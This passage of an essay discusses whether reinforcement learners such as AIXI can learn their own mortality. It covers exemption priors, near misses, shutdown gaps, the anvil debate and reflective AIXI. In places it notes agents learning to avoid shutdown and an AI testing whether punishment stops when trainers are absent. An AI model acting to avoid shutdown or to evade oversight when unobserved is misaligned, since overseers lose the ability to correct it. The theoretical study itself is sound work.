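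Suppose the agent also starts with a 1% probability that it is exempt. If it isn't, its chance of surviving 20 steps is about 12.4%, averaged over the risks it still considers possible. Surviving those steps therefore raises the probability that it is exempt to about 7.5%.

| Evidence so far | Estimated risk if not exempt | Probability of being exempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1% |
| 10 of 100 others die | 0.108 | 1% |
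| The agent then survives 20 steps | 0.090 | 7.5% |
| The agent survives 50 steps | 0.072 | 50.5% |

An agent that conditions on its survival would stay at the second row.

A prior based on simplicity usually makes exemption much less likely than 1%, because a program that exempts one individual has to specify which one. Suppose this takes 20 extra bits, as the safe counterpart did in the AIXI example, but the risk is 0.01 per step. The agent must then survive about 1,380 steps, rather than the 132 in that example, before it considers exemption as likely as mortality. A mortal agent still has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. Each further bit adds about 69 steps and halves that chance.

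So a prior can allow for exemption and still keep most mortal agents right about themselves for as long as they live. It has to make exemption so improbable that few of them survive long enough to doubt their mortality.

### Exemptions that others share

The agent can test for an exemption that some of the others also have. If 10 of 100 people die in one step, everyone could have a risk of 0.1, or half could have a risk of 0.2 while the other half are immune. The agent can tell which is true by watching more steps. If everyone has the same risk, about 10% of those still alive will die at each step. If half are immune, the death rate will fall to about 2.4% by the tenth step, and about 50 people will never die.

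If an agent learned in this way that half of all people are immune, it would be right, after surviving 20 steps, to be about 99% sure that it is immune too. Unlike an agent that thinks it alone might be exempt, it would have a population of immune people to compare itself with.

The others must also be able to die separately from the agent. Suppose the only danger is a disaster that has a 0.1 chance of striking at each step and kills everyone at once. An agent alive after 20 steps has seen no deaths, whether it began with 100 companions or none, so the companions give it no further evidence about the disaster.

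### How often accidents happen and how often they kill

An agent without companions may still have accidents. Let P be the chance of an accident at each step and L its lethality, the chance that an accident kills. Jack knew how deadly eruptions were, but this agent knows neither P nor L. The probability of its record takes the same form as Jack's, with 1 − L as the chance of surviving an accident. P and L appear in separate factors, so if the agent's prior treats them as independent, it can estimate each one separately. With uniform priors, after n steps and k survived accidents, its estimate of P is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and its estimate of L is

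estimated lethality = 1 / (k + 2)

This is the formula for an unknown constant risk, with accidents in place of steps. An agent that has survived three accidents in 30 steps estimates that accidents happen at 12.5% of steps and kill 20% of the time. If accidents actually killed 90% of the time, only one agent in a thousand would survive three of them, but each survivor would still estimate 20%.

Many survivors of a very deadly danger have no near misses to learn from. If P is 0.1 and L is 0.9, about 6% of agents survive 30 steps, and 72% of those have never had an accident. They estimate their risk of dying at the next step at about 1.6%, but the true risk is 9%.

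A near miss can still raise an agent's estimated risk of death. After 29 quiet steps, the agent puts its risk of death at the next step at 1/31 × 1/2, or 1.6%. If it then has an accident and survives, the estimate rises to 2/32 × 1/3, or 2.1%. The estimated accident rate nearly doubles, which outweighs the fall in estimated lethality from 1/2 to 1/3. Surviving still makes each deadly hypothesis less probable relative to its safe counterpart, but the agent now gives more weight to hypotheses with frequent accidents, some of which also carry a higher overall risk of death.

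That result depends on a prior that spreads probability evenly over the possible values of L. If the agent had instead started with a probability of one half that accidents are harmless to it, and spread the rest evenly, surviving three accidents would raise that probability to 80% and lower its estimate of L to 0.04.

Other people's accidents can correct the estimate. Suppose the agent has survived three accidents and then sees ten other people have the same kind of accident, and nine of them die. If it thinks accidents are equally dangerous for everyone, its estimate of L rises from 0.2 to 10/15, or 0.67. If it instead repeats David's mistake with the centenarians and collects stories from ten people who survived such an accident, its estimate falls to 1/15, or 0.07.

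### How close the miss was

Sometimes an agent also knows how close an accident came. Suppose rocks fall at random on a plain, and any rock that lands within a metre of the agent is a direct hit. Over 1,000 steps, the agent records 50 rocks that land between one and ten metres away. That ring has 99 times the area of the circle inside it, so the agent can estimate that a direct hit happens about once every 2,000 steps, even though it has never been hit.

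The agent still doesn't know whether a direct hit would kill it, but damage from the nearer misses may offer a clue. If a rock landing five metres away covers its camera with dust, one at three metres cracks the lens and one at two metres breaks its arm, the agent has some reason to expect worse from a direct hit. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, treat death as the extreme case of such damage. They define a terminal state as an unrecoverable one in which an agent's sensors, decision-making and limbs no longer work. They propose simulations in which accumulated damage makes an agent's sensors less precise, or in which its joints can fail. An agent there would have to include the condition of its own body in its predictions.

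Damage gives the agent observations that get steadily worse as death approaches, which survival alone does not. But the agent must still extrapolate, because everything it has seen also fits the hypothesis that damage always stops just short of destroying it.

The extrapolation may also lead the agent to predict something other than death. An agent that expects its cameras to fail one by one may predict a blank screen, which is still an observation. This may not matter for an agent that only maximises reward, because death and zero reward forever have the same value to it. If such an agent expects its rewards to stop when its last camera fails, it will protect itself as if it expected to die.

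### Gaps in experience

An agent can also find evidence that its experience has been interrupted before. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that is switched off for repairs and later switched back on. Like a person waking from a coma, the agent can compare what it saw before and after, and conclude that there is a gap in its experience. After enough gaps, it can reason about them from its own history.

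Majeed argues that this experience is not enough for the agent to reason about being switched off for good. Every gap it knows about has ended. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior over the chance that a shutdown is permanent. After waking from five shutdowns, it puts that chance at 1/7, or about 14%, and after 50 at about 2%. It learns from the gaps that shutdowns happen and how often, but each time it wakes, it lowers its estimate of the chance that the next one will be permanent.

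Designers could give the agent a very low reward each time it wakes, so that it learns to avoid shutdowns, but Majeed notes that this could be expensive. He suggests representing death by a special signal that the environment sends forever. He adds that an agent can reason about this signal only if it has met it before or starts with enough belief that termination is possible. An agent cannot come back from a signal that lasts forever, so to reason about permanent death it must rely on its prior.

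The agent may learn something useful from how long its shutdowns last. If some lasted a day, others a month and one ten years, it can reasonably expect that some would last past the point where anything it cares about could still be affected. An agent that wants to achieve something by a certain date has nearly as much reason to avoid a thousand-year shutdown as to avoid death.

### The anvil

A long argument about AIXI also concerns bodily damage, and it began with the question of whether AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head. AIXI is uncomputable, so the argument is about a physical machine that approximates it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates AIXI's usual situation with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he never has to think about himself as part of it, whereas a robot's computer is in the same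 world as the anvil.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the argument as a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, and draws on objections by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bensinger objects that AIXI's hypotheses are about what will produce its next observations, and that none of them represents the machine doing the calculation as "me". Xia suggests giving AIXI a scanner that reads its own transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still assume that, whatever happened to the transistors, it would keep choosing its actions by updating on intact memories.

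In the dialogue, AIXI can't expect its own death. Cole Wyeth objects in a much later comment that AIXI's standard hypotheses do include programs that stop producing output, and that such a program could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

One of Bensinger's two replies to proposals of this kind is that a program that stops describes the end of everything, not a world that carries on without AIXI. This limitation matters if the designers want the machine to care about what happens after it is gone, but a machine that cares only about its own rewards would avoid both outcomes.

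His other reply is that adding a special rule for stopping makes a program longer, so a prior based on simplicity will favour the version that never stops. He argues that AIXI would regard its own death roughly as someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast would regard the chance that the universe will end if they try again, because nothing in its past looks like an ending.

### What a simple program would predict

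A commenter called Cyan disagrees about which program is simpler. AIXI's better hypotheses simulate a whole world, including the machine AIXI runs on. If an anvil flattens that machine in the simulation, a program that keeps supplying ordinary observations has to make the machine an exception to the physics that applies to everything else. Another commenter, itaibn0, objects that all of AIXI's hypotheses have to treat the machine as special, because they must specify which part of the simulated world produces AIXI's observations.

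Both commenters seem to be right. Any program that simulates the world needs some bits to specify where AIXI's camera is. But once the camera is in pieces, a program that reads its signal has nothing to read, and will produce blanks or get stuck. To keep showing AIXI the laboratory, the program would need extra instructions for making up the images. If those take 20 bits, AIXI's prior odds against the longer program are about a million to one, even if it has never dropped the anvil.

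Bensinger's argument works better against programs that only continue patterns in the data. An AIXI that has seen little may well favour such programs, since a short record doesn't justify the extra length of a program that simulates a world. It may therefore be most reckless when it is new. Cyan says something similar about children, and that his own would have been maimed or killed long ago if their parents hadn't watched them.

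### Whether AIXI can see itself in another machine

Bensinger thinks people avoid anvils largely because they see themselves as one mind among many. When others die or suffer brain damage, they draw conclusions about similar beings, including themselves. He argues that AIXI can't do this, because it isn't in its own hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states the technical point more cautiously. An environment that contains another AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so it falls outside AIXI's hypothesis class. Theorems that assume the true environment is in that class therefore no longer apply, but this doesn't prove that AIXI must fail.

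A commenter called matheist proposes putting several approximations of AIXI in a room with cameras and mirrors, and letting each read the others' observations and rewards. In time, the simplest explanation of all these records might be that the same kind of process produces each of them. If someone then dropped an anvil on one agent, the others would read garbage from it and conclude that they should stay away from anvils.

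Another commenter had already objected to an earlier version that a twin's destruction is just one more observation to the survivor, whose own observations continue. That is true of every agent that sees another die. Whether the survivor can learn from the death that it is mortal too depends on whether its prior makes the twin's fate evidence about its own. This doesn't require a complete model of the twin, just as people don't need a complete theory of the brain to learn from other people's deaths that they too will die.

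In a variation by itaibn0, a single AIXI runs on several machines in different cities. When one is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. If AIXI starts with a uniform prior over the chance of losing its view when a machine is destroyed, and this has happened with three machines, it should assign an 80% probability to it happening with a fourth. Another commenter asks why AIXI would care, and itaibn0 answers that no rational agent should care about losing machines unless the loss makes its goals harder to achieve. The last machine is still a special case because AIXI has never been without any machines, so it again has to rely on its prior to treat the last one like the others.

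Wyeth reports in the comments that Hutter expects the problem not to matter in practice. In Wyeth's rough summary, an agent with a camera will see its own hand holding a pen and read what it has written. It will use the effects of its actions to model its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its choices. Unfortunately, that part is one of the most important for the anvil problem.

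### Training and innate caution

Xia also proposes punishing AIXI a little whenever it approaches a cliff or a volcano. Bensinger sees three difficulties:

1. AIXI learns what its trainers consider dangerous, which may not be what is dangerous.
2. Small punishments won't deter it if it suspects that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff.
3. It can notice that punishments come only when someone has a hand near the button, and test what happens when nobody does.

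The third difficulty is the most serious for the question of mortality. If AIXI tests the edge of the cliff alone, it will find that the punishments have stopped. It will correctly learn that its trainers caused them, but it will still know nothing about the fall.

In *Anvil Problem*, Fox reports an argument for repairing AIXI differently, by redefining its off-policy behaviour. Off-policy behaviour is what AIXI does after a history that includes actions it would not have chosen, for example because a person took over its controls for a while.

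Several defenders say the problem affects every agent that learns by trial and error in a world where some mistakes are permanent. One participant in the discussion *Failures of an embodied AIXI* says an AIXI that can rewrite its own code would probably replace itself with something useless, because it starts without a good model of self-modification. The participant says the same of any other agent that starts without detailed information about its environment. A commenter called V_V thinks people overcome the problem through innate priors and teaching, and that something similar could work for AIXI.

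Bensinger answers that a newborn would drop an anvil on itself because it has seen too little, but he thinks AIXI would do so because its prior is wrong in a way that no amount of data would correct. He concedes to Cyan that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

The calculations about exemption suggest that the two kinds of mistake are harder to separate than this implies. An agent that starts out convinced it is exempt from death will stay convinced however much data it gets about other people's deaths, whether or not it is an AIXI. People avoid the mistake because their priors give little weight to exemption, and AIXI avoids it too if its prior does the same. That depends on how many bits it takes to describe the invented view from a broken camera, which nobody in the debate calculates.

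### Putting the agent's actions inside its model

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct way to try to remove the separation between AIXI and its world, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs that it freely chooses and predicts only its observations. Joint AIXI models actions and observations as a single sequence produced by the same rules, so it must also predict its own actions.

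This can go wrong in a very simple world, where each observation copies the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole record of observations tends to zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI assigns to the same record stays above a fixed positive number. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, which follow no computable pattern. Joint AIXI might never choose them itself, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

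They also find that normalising joint AIXI's predictions partly solves the problem. The normalised version learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions, as long as the observations never end. But like any agent with normalised predictions, it rules out its own death, so it could represent an anvil as the start of an endless blank screen but not as the end of its experience.

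Wyeth and Hutter compare several other designs. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as its environment and plans only one step ahead. An earlier model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring goes further and treats the agent as only a collection of bits inside the program that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

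Wyeth and Hutter think most highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2015. Its hypotheses can call a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that call the oracle themselves. This puts reflective AIXI at the same level of computability as the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include a world containing another reflective AIXI. They say its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

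Reflective AIXI overcomes Bensinger's objection that AIXI cannot fully understand its own twin. But if it watches an anvil crush that twin, it can accurately model how the twin made decisions and still consider the hypothesis that the anvil ended the twin's observations but would not end the agent's.
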